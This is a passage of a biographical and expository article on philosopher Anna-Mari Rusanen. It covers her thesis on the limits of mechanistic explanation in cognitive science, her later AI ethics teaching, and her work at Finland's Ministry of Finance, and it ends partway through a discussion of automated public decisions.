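# Anna-Mari Rusanen: from the philosophy of cognitive science to AI ethics

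## Training and posts at the University of Helsinki

Anna-Mari Rusanen is a philosopher of cognitive science and artificial intelligence who trained, and later taught, at the University of Helsinki. Cognitive science studies minds and other intelligent systems as systems that process information. Rusanen's early work, a 2014 doctoral thesis and the papers behind it, examines what it takes to explain how a mind does what it does, and is mainly of interest to philosophers of science. Around 2017, Rusanen began working on AI. This work includes teaching, a post at Finland's Ministry of Finance and Ethics of AI, a free online course for anyone interested. Information processing connects the two parts of Rusanen's career, since cognitive scientists study it in both brains and machines.

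Start dates for Rusanen's posts are mostly missing from the public record. A document may show Rusanen in a post in 2018, for example, but the appointment could be much older.

### The doctorate

As a graduate student, Rusanen belonged to the university's Cognitive Science Unit. In *On Explaining Cognitive Phenomena*, Rusanen (2014) praises the unit as liberal, ambitious and open to many disciplines, and adds that the thesis would never have got started without that spirit. Rusanen did the doctoral research in the Department of Philosophy under two philosophers of science, Petri Ylikoski and Matti Sintonen. On an undated student homepage, *Anna-Mari Rusanen*, Rusanen quoted the American philosopher W. V. Quine's line "Philosophy of science is philosophy enough" and gave the project the working title "The Nature of Neurocognitive Explanation", placing it in the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience.

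The project on that homepage was to find out whether the mechanistic framework (explained below) can adequately describe models of how the mind and brain are built. The title of the finished thesis, *On Explaining Cognitive Phenomena: The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation*, suggests an answer. Rusanen defended it in the Faculty of Arts on 5 December 2014. The pre-examiners, the outside experts who read a thesis before its defence at a Finnish university, were Paul Thagard and Oron Shagrir. Thagard is known for work on how scientists' concepts change, and Rusanen's last paper is about conceptual change. Shagrir writes on computation in the brain, and Rusanen cites Shagrir's work in the introductory essay.

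That essay runs to about forty pages, and five papers follow it. Rusanen wrote the first three, published in 2007, 2011 and 2012, with Otto Lappi, and the other two alone. "On Relevance" was still under review when the thesis went to print, and the other, on conceptual change, had appeared in *Science & Education* in 2014. Conceptual change happens when a learner gives up one way of understanding a subject for another. Rusanen jokes in the preface that dissertations are typical examples of it, because the student begins with bad ideas and slowly swaps them for slightly better ones.

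At least seven years passed between the first paper and the defence. During that time Rusanen belonged to a circle of philosophers of science around Academy Professor Uskali Mäki, and writes in the preface that Mäki's insistence on precise argument and clear concepts influenced the whole group. Through CONCHAMO, a project on conceptual change and science learning, Rusanen also came to know the physicist Ismo Koponen's research group, and credits it with a deep influence. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gave feedback on the papers with Lappi, which dispute Piccinini's account of computation. Rusanen also thanks colleagues and students at "EAL", which the preface doesn't explain, so Rusanen seems to have done some teaching outside the university as well.

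### Otto Lappi

Lappi is a cognitive scientist at the same university and, unlike Rusanen, an experimenter. Lappi also took a doctorate in 2014. According to *Personal Homepage of Otto Lappi*, the research used eye-tracking equipment on real roads to measure where drivers look as they steer through a curve. Since 2017 Lappi has led the Traffic Research Unit, a laboratory that dates from 1971 and studies how people behave in traffic, both on the road and in simulators. *Otto Lappi*, a profile from NetIAS, a network of institutes for advanced study, lists Lappi's present posts as tenured senior university lecturer, head of the laboratory CogEyeSimLab, and research fellow at the Helsinki Collegium for Advanced Studies from 2025 to 2028. In the fellowship project, Lappi compares human and artificial intelligence and studies why people are still better at ordinary physical skills such as making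 a sandwich.

In the preface, Rusanen calls the first three papers the result of a common intellectual journey. Rusanen credits Lappi with enthusiasm, a critical attitude, a passion for details and above all an "in-depth knowledge of cognitive sciences", without which the papers "would have been far less".

The central argument of the thesis probably belongs to both Rusanen and Lappi. In the introductory essay, Rusanen mostly writes "we" when restating it. Lappi is the first author of the 2011 paper and has research interests that include the philosophical foundations of cognitive science, so Lappi probably contributed to the philosophy as well as the science.

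### After the thesis

The next firm date is the start of 2018, when *Tekoäly ja ihmiskognitio* ("Artificial intelligence and human cognition"; Lappi, Rusanen and Pekkanen 2018) appeared in that year's first issue of the Finnish magazine *Tieteessä tapahtuu*. Its author note lists Rusanen as a *tutkijatohtori*, or postdoctoral researcher, in cognitive science at the Department of Digital Humanities. Rusanen's employment between the defence and that note is much less clear, though the postdoctoral post may cover some of the gap.

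Rusanen kept working with philosophers after moving to another department. *Epistemic risks in AI-based science* (Koskinen and Rusanen, 2018) was a talk the two gave together at the University of Stuttgart that year. An epistemic risk is, roughly, a risk of ending up with false or badly grounded beliefs. The university's entry for the talk lists both Digital Humanities and TINT, the Centre for Philosophy of Social Science, among the speakers' units. Rusanen's thesis thanks TINT, among other groups, and Inkeri Koskinen, who is probably the co-speaker.

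By November 2020 Rusanen was a university lecturer in cognitive science and coordinator of the Ethics of AI course, according to *The Ethics of AI online course urges us...*, an announcement from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). The University of Helsinki runs this research centre with Aalto University and the state research company VTT.

Rusanen's own tie to FCAI is less clear. Two undated speaker biographies, The Shift's *Anna-Mari Rusanen* and MyData's *Anna-Mari Rusanen*, give the affiliation as "FCAI / University of Helsinki". Their wording is nearly identical, so they probably come from one text and count as one piece of evidence. Neither gives a job title at FCAI, and the only post they mention is the lectureship, which suggests that Rusanen belonged to the FCAI community but was employed by the university.

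The Shift's version also lists Rusanen as principal investigator in a research group, Philosophy of Intelligent Cognitive Systems (PICS). The cognitive scientists describe the group on a page they share with Lappi's laboratory, the University of Helsinki's Traffic Research Unit (TRU). The group's topics seem to reflect Rusanen's two interests. Computational explanations, models and the nature of mental representations come from the thesis. Others belong to AI: how people and machines affect each other's thinking, methods for taking apart and manipulating machine-learning systems, and explainability, the demand that people can be given reasons they understand for an AI system's outputs.

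It is uncertain whether Rusanen still holds these posts in late 2026. The University of Helsinki publishes a list of experts for journalists and others, *Researchers specialised in artificial intelligence, data science and algorithms*. An undated version lists Rusanen as "university lecturer and principal investigator", with AI philosophy, AI ethics, human-machine cognitive interaction and cognitive science as fields. That version is probably from 2023 or later, because another researcher's entry mentions large language models and GPT. The version updated on 6 July 2026 has no entry matching Rusanen's. This is weak evidence of a departure, since the university warns that the list is only an overview and far from complete. But the most obvious confirmation is now missing, so the lectureship and the PICS role are best treated as Rusanen's last known posts.

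### Mechanisms and levels

The thesis is about how well two ideas from other people fit together. One is mechanistic explanation, which means explaining a phenomenon by describing the organised parts and activities that produce it. For example, suppose an old mechanical cash register shows 2.70 and the cashier keys in 4.80. Each key turns a numbered wheel by a set number of teeth. When the wheel for tens of cents passes nine, a lever moves the euro wheel forward by one, and the register shows 7.50. Describing the wheels, the lever and how they connect explains how the register reached that total.

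The point of this account is clearer when it is compared with an older one, which philosophers had drawn mainly from physics and in which explaining something means bringing it under a general law. According to Rusanen, William Bechtel and others began to look closely at the biological sciences in the 1970s and 1980s and found that the older account fitted them poorly. Biologists studying a complex system often built a model of one particular mechanism and offered no law. Philosophers later extended the newer account to neuroscience, psychology and even the social sciences. Cognitive scientists were receptive because many of them already worked by reverse engineering. They took a complicated ability, such as recognising objects by sight, broke it into simpler tasks, and asked how a brain or a computer carries out each one.

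For mechanists, the elements of an explanatory model have to match real parts of the system. The model should also cover how the process starts and stops, and what would happen if somebody interfered, for example by removing the lever (the register would then show 6.50). The organisation of the parts matters as much as the parts themselves, since the same wheels in a heap couldn't add numbers. Philosophers disagree over whether the explanation is the mechanism itself or a model of it, but both camps want the model to represent the mechanism accurately. On the leading definitions, a mechanism is causal, and its parts take up space and work over time.

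Rusanen relies on the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between three kinds of such explanations. An etiological explanation cites earlier causes, such as the cashier pressing a key to open the drawer. A constitutive explanation describes the internal parts that open the drawer, such as the spring and the latch. A contextual explanation shows what the drawer contributes to a larger system, here the shop's handling of money.

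The other idea comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that understanding an information-processing system requires answering three different questions, which he illustrated with a cash register.

The top level, the computational level, concerns what a system computes and why. A cash register computes addition, and Marr explained why it adds rather than multiplies by looking at what shoppers expect of a fair bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying something and then returning it should leave the customer where they began. Multiplication fails this test because a single free item would make the whole basket free. Marr held that these rules pick out addition, though strictly they exclude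 a few exotic alternatives only if we add another rule, such as that any number of identical items costs that many times the price of one. All of this can be worked out without examining the register's mechanism.

The next level down is the algorithm, which includes both the procedure the system uses to get from input to output and the form in which it represents the numbers. The mechanical register uses decimal digits and carries a one when a column passes nine. An electronic till may store the same prices as strings of ones and zeros and carry by a different rule. A third machine could reach the same total of 7.50 by starting from 2.70 and counting up one cent at a time for 480 steps.

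The lowest level is implementation, the physical material that carries out the procedure. The old register uses metal wheels, a modern till uses transistors, and a shop assistant adding up on paper uses a brain, a hand and a pencil. A task can be done by many algorithms, each of which can run in many materials.

The word "computational" can mislead here, because in ordinary speech everything a cash register does is computation. Rusanen and Lappi reserve "computational explanation" for Marr's top level, which explains what the task is and why it imposes the requirements it does. The mechanist's wheels and levers cover the implementation, and carrying the one is a real process that these parts perform step by step. The fairness of a bill explains why the register has to add, but it is not a part of the register and does not move its wheels.

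## What Rusanen and Lappi argued about explaining the mind

In several papers from 2004 onwards, Gualtiero Piccinini proposed that computational explanations are mechanistic. On this view, a scientist explains a computing system by describing its parts, what each part does and how they fit together, much as for a heart or an engine. A computing system differs from other mechanisms in that it takes in and puts out strings of symbols, and a rule gives the output for each input. In the old cash register, the strings are prices and the rule is column-by-column addition with carrying.

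In *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences* (2007), Rusanen and Lappi agreed that mechanisms can explain how a brain carries out a computation, which covers Marr's two lower levels and which they call performance. They doubted that the same is true of competence, meaning what a task requires in principle. A theory of visual competence, for example, states how a three-dimensional scene can be worked out from two flat images, one in each eye. It leaves out memory, attention and motivation, although these affect what a person sees on a given occasion. Rusanen and Lappi gave two arguments against extending Piccinini's account to theories of competence.

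### Explaining downwards

A constitutive mechanistic explanation always runs from the parts up to the whole. For example, the heart pumps blood because its muscle fibres contract together, on a signal that specialised muscle cells in the heart produce and pass on. Rusanen and Lappi's first argument is that a computational explanation can run the other way, from the whole down to the parts. On their account, a retinal cell's wiring can be explained by the fact that wiring of that kind computes some quantity x, and a change in a synapse by the fact that it stores a value the brain needs for a later calculation.

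A better example, which they take from Marr, is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The brain presumably has a network with two stable states, but Marr thought that few people would be satisfied with an explanation that stopped there, because it leaves out the fact that the flat drawing fits two different solid cubes equally well. This ambiguity is part of the task of recovering three dimensions from two, and it explains why the network should have two stable states.

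Their other case is the random-dot stereogram, a pair of dot patterns in which a shape stands out in depth when each eye sees a different one. The visual system has to work out which dots in the two patterns match. Marr identified a few rules that any good matching procedure should follow, such as giving each dot at most one match. These rules let a scientist reject some algorithms that look plausible at first and explain why a visual system would use one algorithm rather than another.

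Rusanen and Lappi later pointed out that a human and a robot that face the same task can share one computational explanation, even though the human evolved and an engineer built the robot. They therefore ruled out reading "because it computes x" as shorthand for the evolutionary claim that animals whose retinas computed x left more offspring. That reading would make it an ordinary explanation by earlier causes.

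### Mechanisms without a location

Lappi and Rusanen developed the second argument in their 2011 paper on Turing machines, which are mathematical models of step-by-step computation. They noticed that "computing mechanism" has two meanings in cognitive science. A concrete mechanism is a brain or a computer at work. Its symbols are physical states, and its computation takes time. An abstract mechanism is a formal structure. Mathematicians define a computation as a sequence of strings, each following from the one before by fixed instructions, rather like the lines of a proof. The definition includes no causes, places or times. Rusanen describes such computations as abstract in an "almost platonic sense".

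The leading definitions of a mechanism require causes and a location, so they don't cover explanations that appeal to abstract mechanisms. According to Rusanen, such an explanation tracks a formal dependency between a kind of task and the information processing that the task requires. The following example illustrates the idea but is not Rusanen's own.

Suppose someone has to sort three numbered cards and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The cards could start in any of 6 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most 2 × 2 = 4 orders, and the worst case takes three comparisons. Four cards can start in 24 orders, and four comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 of them, so sorting four cards takes at least five comparisons in the worst case. In general, sorting n items takes at least k comparisons in the worst case, where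 k is the smallest whole number for which 2ᵏ is at least n!, the number of possible orders.

This limit is the same for a person, a laptop and a brain. Faster hardware makes each comparison quicker, but sorting four cards still needs five comparisons. The explanation also covers hypothetical cases. If the lowest of the four cards is already known, only 6 orders remain and three comparisons are enough. Yet the fact that 24 is larger than 16 is not part of any machine and doesn't cause anything to move.

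But the limit applies only to systems that learn the order by comparing pairs. A machine that reads the number on each card and drops the card into a numbered slot doesn't have to compare anything. Knowing whether the limit applies to a particular brain therefore requires finding out how that brain sorts, which gives a mechanist grounds to object.

### The objections

Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds that a computational model explains a phenomenon to the extent that it describes the mechanism responsible for it. A model that doesn't describe the mechanism may still describe or predict the phenomenon accurately, but it does not explain it. Kaplan and Piccinini accused Rusanen and Lappi of "computational chauvinism", the belief that scientists can construct and confirm computational explanations of human abilities independently of how the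 brain implements them. Kaplan adds that Marr did not hold this belief, since Marr denied that every algorithm with the right inputs and outputs explains equally well how a particular system performs its task.

Rusanen replies that the question has changed. Rusanen agrees that the brain's actual structure matters for explaining how a particular brain performs a computation, which is a matter of performance, but argues that what the task requires doesn't logically depend on the brain. If that is chauvinism, Rusanen is happy to accept the label. This answers half of the charge well, since proving that four cards take five comparisons requires no evidence about the brain. But Kaplan and Piccinini also asked about confirmation, and confirming that people actually face this task under these restrictions does require evidence about people.

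Marcin Miłkowski, another mechanist, raised what Rusanen regards as a more serious problem. Rusanen and Lappi say that a computational explanation answers questions such as "What is the goal of this computation?", but the answer may only describe the task. Saying that a cash register adds, for example, doesn't explain anything about the register. Rusanen agrees that a mere task description would explain nothing, and offers a test for distinguishing one from an explanation, based on James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. In Woodward's theory, a good explanation shows how things would have been under other conditions. Rusanen drops the requirement that the conditions be causes. A description of a formal dependency then counts as an explanation if it shows why a task creates one constraint rather than another, and how the constraint would change if the task did.

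The sorting example passes this test and "the register adds" does not, so the distinction looks real. Miłkowski could still say that the example explains something about sorting but doesn't yet explain any physical sorter. In *Beyond Formal Structure*, he makes a related complaint against the philosopher David Chalmers, arguing that the abstract models of computability theory leave out the causal structure of physical computers, which a full account of computation has to include.

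Rusanen also takes up an objection to the argument about direction. Mechanists accept contextual explanations, like the one that cites the shop's handling of money to explain the cash drawer, and these run from the larger system to the smaller one too. The 2007 paper had left them out and considered only constitutive explanations. Rusanen concedes that the argument fails if computational explanations are contextual. William Bechtel may have had this in mind when he wrote that computational explanations deal with mechanisms "in context".

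Rusanen answers that the larger mechanism in a contextual explanation is still a causal system with a location, whereas a computational explanation refers to an abstract mechanism. Rusanen calls it an open question how far the two kinds overlap. Rusanen's answer is taken directly from the second argument. So the direction of explanation can't settle the dispute by itself, and the case against Piccinini depends on whether abstract mechanisms can explain anything.

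### The view after 2014

In the journal *Synthese* in 2016, Rusanen and Lappi again defended their central claim that computational explanations are genuine explanations that track formal, non-causal dependencies. Piccinini and Carl Craver had suggested that such explanations are sketches, meaning incomplete descriptions of a mechanism with gaps for neuroscientists to fill. Rusanen and Lappi replied that computational explanations don't have gaps of this kind because they don't describe mechanisms.

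They were more cautious on other points. They presented Marr's sense of "computational" as one legitimate use of the word, without claiming it is the correct or most useful one. They now rejected the chauvinism label. They defended independence in how a scientist formulates a single hypothesis, but accepted that computational neuroscience can't stay independent of the rest of science in the longer run. This largely answers the worry about confirmation.

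Harbecke and Shagrir offered some support in *The role of the environment in computational explanations* (2019). (Shagrir had been a pre-examiner of Rusanen's thesis.) They imagine an aircraft marshaller who raises both arms when he hears a beep in each ear, and one arm when he hears a beep in only one. At an airport, the pilots move only when both arms are up, so the marshaller computes the logical function AND. On an aircraft carrier, the helicopter pilots react to one raised arm just as they do to two, so the marshaller computes OR with the same movements. One therefore has to look at a system's surroundings to say which function it computes.

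Harbecke and Shagrir then change how the signals travel. The marshaller now sits in the control tower, colleagues whisper the beeps, and a robot on the runway raises its arms at the press of a button. The computation stays the same even though the causes are different. They find the same pattern in Marr's theory of how vision detects edges. The visual system looks for places where light intensity changes sharply, which works because in our world such changes usually come from the boundaries of objects. This explanation mentions the world but doesn't trace the path from object to eye, and it would still hold if a camera and a tablet came in between.

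This partly supports Rusanen and Lappi, because it separates context from contextual mechanism. But Harbecke and Shagrir lean towards the view that computational explanations are mechanistic, though at least some have non-mechanistic aspects. They mention Rusanen and Lappi's view of what does the explaining, but prefer their own view that it is a mathematical similarity between the visual process and the scene.

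Limitative explanations, which explain why computation cannot solve certain problems in principle or in practice, may give stronger support. A small example is the impossibility of sorting four cards in four comparisons. It is hard to see what mechanism could explain an impossibility that holds for every machine of a certain type. But limitative explanations are also awkward for Rusanen's borrowed test, because although we can ask what would happen with fewer cards, nobody can intervene to make 24 smaller than 16.

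Other philosophers have explained the use of computational models without appealing to the competence level. In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond argues that cognitive scientists borrow tools from computing because these are good for modelling causal processes in the brain, much as engineers model a traffic jam as a fluid. Such a model can be good whether or not the brain really is a computer. Richmond mentions in a note that some computational models explain why a system is the way it is, but leaves them aside. Rusanen and Lappi are concerned with those models, so the two accounts hardly conflict. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) do disagree with Rusanen and Lappi. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, they treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation and list Rusanen and Lappi among those who deny that it is causal.

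### What makes a model a model of something

Mechanists want explanatory models to match real mechanisms, so they need to explain what makes a model represent its target. Similarity, the obvious candidate, fails because it is symmetric. If a photograph is similar to a person, the person is equally similar to the photograph, but only the photograph represents anything. Similarity is also vague, because any model resembles its target in some respects and differs in others, and someone has to specify which respects count.

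Many philosophers therefore argued that a model is about whatever its users intend it to be about, and that its relevant features are the ones those users consider relevant. Rusanen objects that intending to represent something scientifically is no better understood than representing it, so appealing to intentions repeats the problem. Worse, a model can fail to capture the causes of a disease even when its users intend it to.

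In *Scientific Models as Information Carrying Artifacts* (2010), Rusanen and Lappi offer an alternative, information semantic account that makes no reference to intentions. On this account, a model represents its target if and only if the model carries information about that target. In an earlier version, *Models as information carrying artifacts*, they start from the fact that scientists compare a model's behaviour with that of the real system. They think this comparison is possible only if the model carries information about the system.

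The information enters the model as scientists build it. They collect data, fit the model, check whether an effect comes from the measuring device, and run parallel experiments to test their assumptions. If this goes well, parts of the model track parts of the world, and for Rusanen those are the relevant parts. The scientists' intentions may guide the work, but they aren't part of the definition.

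Rusanen accepts that this has some odd consequences. For example, if a team believes it has modelled brain activity during reading, but its numbers actually follow the slow warming of the scanner, then on this account the team has no model of reading. It may instead have a model of the scanner, even if nobody ever notices.

Rusanen admits that spelling out how a model carries information is extremely complicated. This is a large gap, because the whole account is built on that notion. For instance, Rusanen says the account makes representation run in only one direction. But on the standard statistical measure, two things always carry the same amount of information about each other, so the direction would have to come from how the model is built. Shagrir asked whether a theory designed for mental representations suits scientific ones. Rusanen tentatively answers that the two may be more alike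 than they seem, if brains themselves build models.

Fictional models are another difficulty, because a model of something that doesn't exist has no target to carry information about. In *Modeling Cognition* (2012), Rusanen and Lappi argue that some fictional models can still explain through their structure, and that their account allows for this. The account also raises the question of how a model can be wrong about its target if it must carry information in order to have one. Geiger and colleagues require that a representation inside a computing system carry information, that the system use that information, and that the representation be able to be mistaken.

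### Several kinds of explanation

Rusanen does not oppose mechanistic explanation. In the 2014 paper on conceptual change, Rusanen sketches a mechanistic explanation of this kind of learning, which would need a precise description of the task and a detailed description of the mechanisms that carry it out. According to Rusanen, many of the "mechanisms" in existing research fail this standard because they are filler terms that give no details.

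Rusanen ends the thesis by calling for pluralism, the view that cognitive science uses several kinds of explanation and that only some are mechanistic. Rusanen gives several reasons besides the argument about competence. Minds tend to look for good solutions to their problems, and a description of causes may not capture what makes one solution better than another. Some models describe how information flows through a system but include little about what carries it. Nick Chater and others have proposed general principles of cognition, such as a preference for simplicity, from which mechanistic models may be derived. Rusanen presents these as open possibilities, most of them drawn from other people's work. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein describes mechanistic theories as still dominant in the field, though they face a growing number of challenges.

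Neural networks are another reason. A mechanistic explanation requires a system that scientists can divide into components, each with its own contribution. Following Bechtel and colleagues, Rusanen notes that some neural networks aren't organised like this, and that no single unit in them does anything that can be described in terms of what the whole network does. Rusanen concludes that such networks need, at the very least, a version of mechanistic explanation that doesn't assume separable parts working in sequence.

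More recent work on artificial networks supports part of this remark. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that had learned to look at two pairs of objects and judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, matched the relation within the second. The natural algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two answers. Researchers looked for groups of neurons that stored the answer for each pair and found none. They did find the answers after rotating the space of the neurons' activity, which means measuring combinations of neurons instead of each one separately. In a simplified case, an answer might depend on the sum of two neurons' activity, so it could be read from the sum but not from either neuron alone.

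So this network can be divided into parts, but those parts aren't neurons. This supports the mechanists, provided they accept such abstract parts. But there has to be some limit on how researchers may redescribe a network. Geiger and colleagues report a 2025 result by Sutter and others that if any redescription is allowed, then under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm. A simple rotation is a modest redescription, and nobody has settled how much further researchers may go before we can no longer learn anything about the network from their findings.

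## The move into AI: an article, new courses and the Ministry of Finance

On 25 October 2017, the Philosophical Society of Finland held an event on AI and philosophy with cognitive scientists and the association Intelligenzia. Otto Lappi, Rusanen and Jami Pekkanen, then a doctoral student in the same department, spoke there. Their contribution was published in January 2018 as *Tekoäly ja ihmiskognitio* and is the earliest firm sign of Rusanen's move into AI.

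The article starts from an idea also in the thesis, that minds and machines both process information. The authors claim that cognitive science is the only field that studies both from exactly the same point of view. They are impatient with the popular question of whether a machine can "really" think.

### Chess pieces and sandwiches

Psychologists often measure intelligence with standardised reasoning tests, but AI researchers want to build machines that can handle tasks requiring intelligence, rather than machines with a high IQ. Some of these tasks, such as seeing, don't feel clever because most people seem to do them just by opening their eyes. Researchers learned from work on machine vision how much pattern recognition and coordination seeing takes. Lappi, Rusanen and Pekkanen therefore define intelligent behaviour as flexible, purposeful action in an environment that is complex, changing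 and partly unpredictable. The environment can't be completely unpredictable, because then nobody could learn anything.

By this standard, chess is an odd test of intelligence. Early AI programs did well at games because the rules define what counts as a move and a win. Rule-based chess programs took about forty years to beat the best human players, and the authors remark that the programs win only if they don't have to move the pieces themselves. The rules don't specify the weight of a bishop, the friction of the board or the angle from which a camera sees it. Sets also vary in size and shape, and some exist only on a screen. So although any child can move the pieces, nobody has fully defined that task for a machine. In Marr's terms, choosing a move and making it are different tasks, and a computational explanation of the choice doesn't explain the movement.

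Anyone facing an open problem like this has to work out what the problem is before solving it, which means telling the relevant from the irrelevant. The authors call this the frame problem. For instance, a robot reaching for a bishop can ignore the colour of the carpet but not a coffee cup in the way of its arm, and it can't examine every fact about the room to find out which ones matter. (Rusanen's thesis had also discussed relevance, but in scientific models.) Real situations are also more uncertain than chess, where the only uncertainty comes from the opponent's choices. They can go wrong in ways nobody has thought of. A rule-based program also can't do much with its skill elsewhere. Unlike the world chess champion, the best chess program can't play poker or make a sandwich.

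Machine learning eased part of this, because a learning program finds patterns in data and doesn't need a programmer to write every rule. The article's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, whose developers had published their results in *Nature* six days before the event. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. Its only feedback was whether it had won or lost, which it used to adjust its neural network. It found strategies that people had missed in thousands of years of play, and its developers called it superhuman. The article mentions in a note that a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, had done much the same in the 1990s.

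Go also bears on the frame problem. A chess player has 20 legal first moves and a Go player has 361, so calculating long sequences of moves becomes impractical sooner in Go, and a program depends more on picking out the few moves worth considering. If AlphaGo Zero can do that, machines may be getting closer to the human ability to see what matters. The authors ask whether programs like it will go on to drive cars or make sandwiches at a hot dog stand.

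They don't quite answer the question, but their examples suggest that success at Go is poor evidence for it. Traffic depends on physics and unwritten customs as well as law, and a driver who doesn't know the customs can't interpret the law properly. A sandwich recipe isn't an algorithm, because the cook has to fill in what it leaves out. AlphaGo Zero had no such gaps to fill, because it started with the complete rules of Go.

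The article's description of AI as narrow is its most dated part. By 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, plan a house renovation and work on loosely defined problems. But in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI still doesn't think or reason as people do.

The authors turn to ethics because human and machine thinking differ. They expected companies to make wide use of self-taught programs, including programs whose solutions no human would have thought of. Such a machine might decide on mortgages, plan the treatment of dying patients or fly a squadron of fighter aircraft. This raises questions about rights and responsibility, both for those who build the machines and for those who use them to advance one group's interests against another's. The authors leave these questions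 open, but they argue that people and machines working together could misunderstand each other or develop systematic biases, and that preventing this takes basic research on how different kinds of minds process information.

The argument is a little too quick. A crude points formula used to reject mortgage applications raises the same question of responsibility, though there is nothing alien about how it works. An unfamiliar way of thinking makes the problem worse mainly because people can't easily predict where the machine will go wrong.

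### The Stuttgart talk and a later paper

Koskinen and Rusanen focused on errors of this unfamiliar kind in a 2018 talk in Stuttgart, at a workshop on epistemic opacity in computer simulation and machine learning. A process is epistemically opaque when people can't follow how it reaches its results. The joint paper behind the talk was still unfinished five years later, but Koskinen (2023) gives its main point in a note to *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Some errors in machine learning come from people, for example from prejudices in the data they have collected, while others come from the way the system itself works.

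Koskinen's example is a weakness that Tom Brown and colleagues had found in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures by what they show. Brown's team designed a sticker that could make a classifier mistake a banana for a toaster. Biased data didn't cause this mistake, so removing prejudice from the data wouldn't have prevented it.

According to Koskinen, the 2023 paper grew out of the unfinished manuscript and would not exist without Rusanen's encouragement. Rusanen also suggested one of its examples. The argument is Koskinen's, and it begins with the fact that scientists in large collaborations can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust each other. This trust is more than the reliance they place on instruments, because colleagues can betray them. Scientists may still rely on an instrument they don't understand, as long as someone trustworthy understands it and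 takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that for many AI systems there is no such person, because the computation is too fast and complex for anyone to follow, and that the systems can't take responsibility themselves.

An obvious reply is that human minds are opaque too. Koskinen answers that a scientific claim doesn't depend on what went on in the scientist's head, because the scientist has to give a justification that others can examine. With an AI system's output, there may be no separate justification to give. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects that if the justification has to include an accurate account of the processes that led to the conclusion, human scientists can't provide one either. If it doesn't, it is unclear why the opacity of AI is a problem. *Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample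 to Koskinen, and concludes that depending on AI in science raises no new problem of this sort.

Koskinen could probably accept that nobody needs an account of the AI system's inner workings, and still ask what else supports the claim. If a laboratory measures a protein and finds the predicted shape, the measurement supports the claim. Koskinen agrees that opacity does no harm when an AI system only suggests an idea that scientists then justify by other means. The worry remains for results that rest on the system's output alone, although a long record of correct predictions may be enough support.

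### Students, officials and a second job

Rusanen's account of the move into AI is mostly about student demand. In an undated University of Helsinki interview, *Understanding the ethics of artificial intelligence is becoming a civic skill*, Rusanen recalls teaching the philosophy of AI in cognitive science when students suddenly began to "flock" to the course, although it was an elective. The university describes Rusanen's courses on the subject as among the first of their kind in Finland and Europe, but gives no dates for them.

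At about the same time, Rusanen started work at the Ministry of Finance, where civil servants were asking the same questions as the students about how AI would affect society. Rusanen had no up-to-date material to give them, which led to the Ethics of AI course.

Descriptions of the ministry post vary slightly. On the course website, the University of Helsinki gives the title as senior specialist on ethical and societal aspects of AI. Rusanen (2021), in *Tekoäly tieteenalojen dialogissa* ("AI in the dialogue between disciplines"), says it covers the societal and scientific questions of AI research.

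Rusanen probably worked at the ministry from 2018 or 2019 until at least 2022, alongside the university lectureship. Rusanen's author note from January 2018 mentions only the university, so the ministry work probably began after that. In the interview, the ministry work comes before the first plans for the online course, which date from late winter 2019. Rusanen signed a ministry document in September 2020 and still held the post in 2021. The interview describes the post as current and probably dates from 2022, because it gives the previous year's student numbers for a course that opened in late 2020. The undated profile from The Shift does not mention the ministry, and it is unclear when the job ended.

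Rusanen signed the 2020 document from JulkICT, the ministry's public-sector IT department. This seems to be the department whose civil servants devised AuroraAI, the Finnish government's national AI programme. The technology researcher Santeri Räisänen describes the programme's history in FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI*. It began in 2017, and its planners imagined a "digital twin" of each citizen, which would use personal data to advise people on life choices and related services.

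AuroraAI ended up much smaller. By late 2023, it existed only as an add-on to Zekki, an online service in which young people answer ten questions about their wellbeing and get recommendations compiled by social workers. In some larger cities, AuroraAI added its own recommendation, which was always outreach youth work, whatever the answers. The system was due to go offline at the end of that year. The ministry put the cost at 10 million euros, and one of its specialists defended the programme as an experiment that had taught officials about the legal limits on government use of data.

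Rusanen's documented role was as general secretary of the Ministry of Finance's national expert group on research into AI and digitalisation. The ministry set up the group in 2020 to discuss current questions and comment on proposals such as new regulations. The Academy of Finland's *Suomeen tarvitaan vastuullisuutta korostava tekoälypolitiikka* ("Finland needs an AI policy that emphasises responsibility") lists it separately from AuroraAI's ethics group.

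The group held a seminar on the future of AI and algorithms in September 2020. Its members then wrote articles based on the panel discussions, which *Tieteessä tapahtuu* published in 2021 with a short introduction by Rusanen. In it she repeats, almost word for word, a point from the 2018 article that AI researchers aren't trying to copy people, and that the more machines differ from us, the more we need to know about how people and machines work together. In 2018 this point supported an argument for cognitive science, but in the introduction she uses it to argue for bringing researchers from many fields into discussion with civil servants. Rusanen, who was the group's secretary and so not a neutral judge, adds that its work had already proved valuable.

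### Advice on automated decisions

The most detailed document from Rusanen's time at the Ministry of Finance (Valtiovarainministeriö) is the ministry's four-page statement *Tekoäly ja digitalisaation tutkimuksen asiantuntijaryhmän lausunto* (2020), which Rusanen signed as the group's secretary on 11 September 2020. The statement comments on a memorandum in which the Ministry of Justice considered how to regulate automated decisions by public authorities.

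The Ministry of Justice wanted to allow such decisions only where they follow mechanically from the law and clear facts, with no room for discretion. The authority would also have to set the rules in advance, which would rule out machine learning. According to the memorandum, the problem with learning systems is that they produce only a prediction based on probabilities, not a legal assessment.

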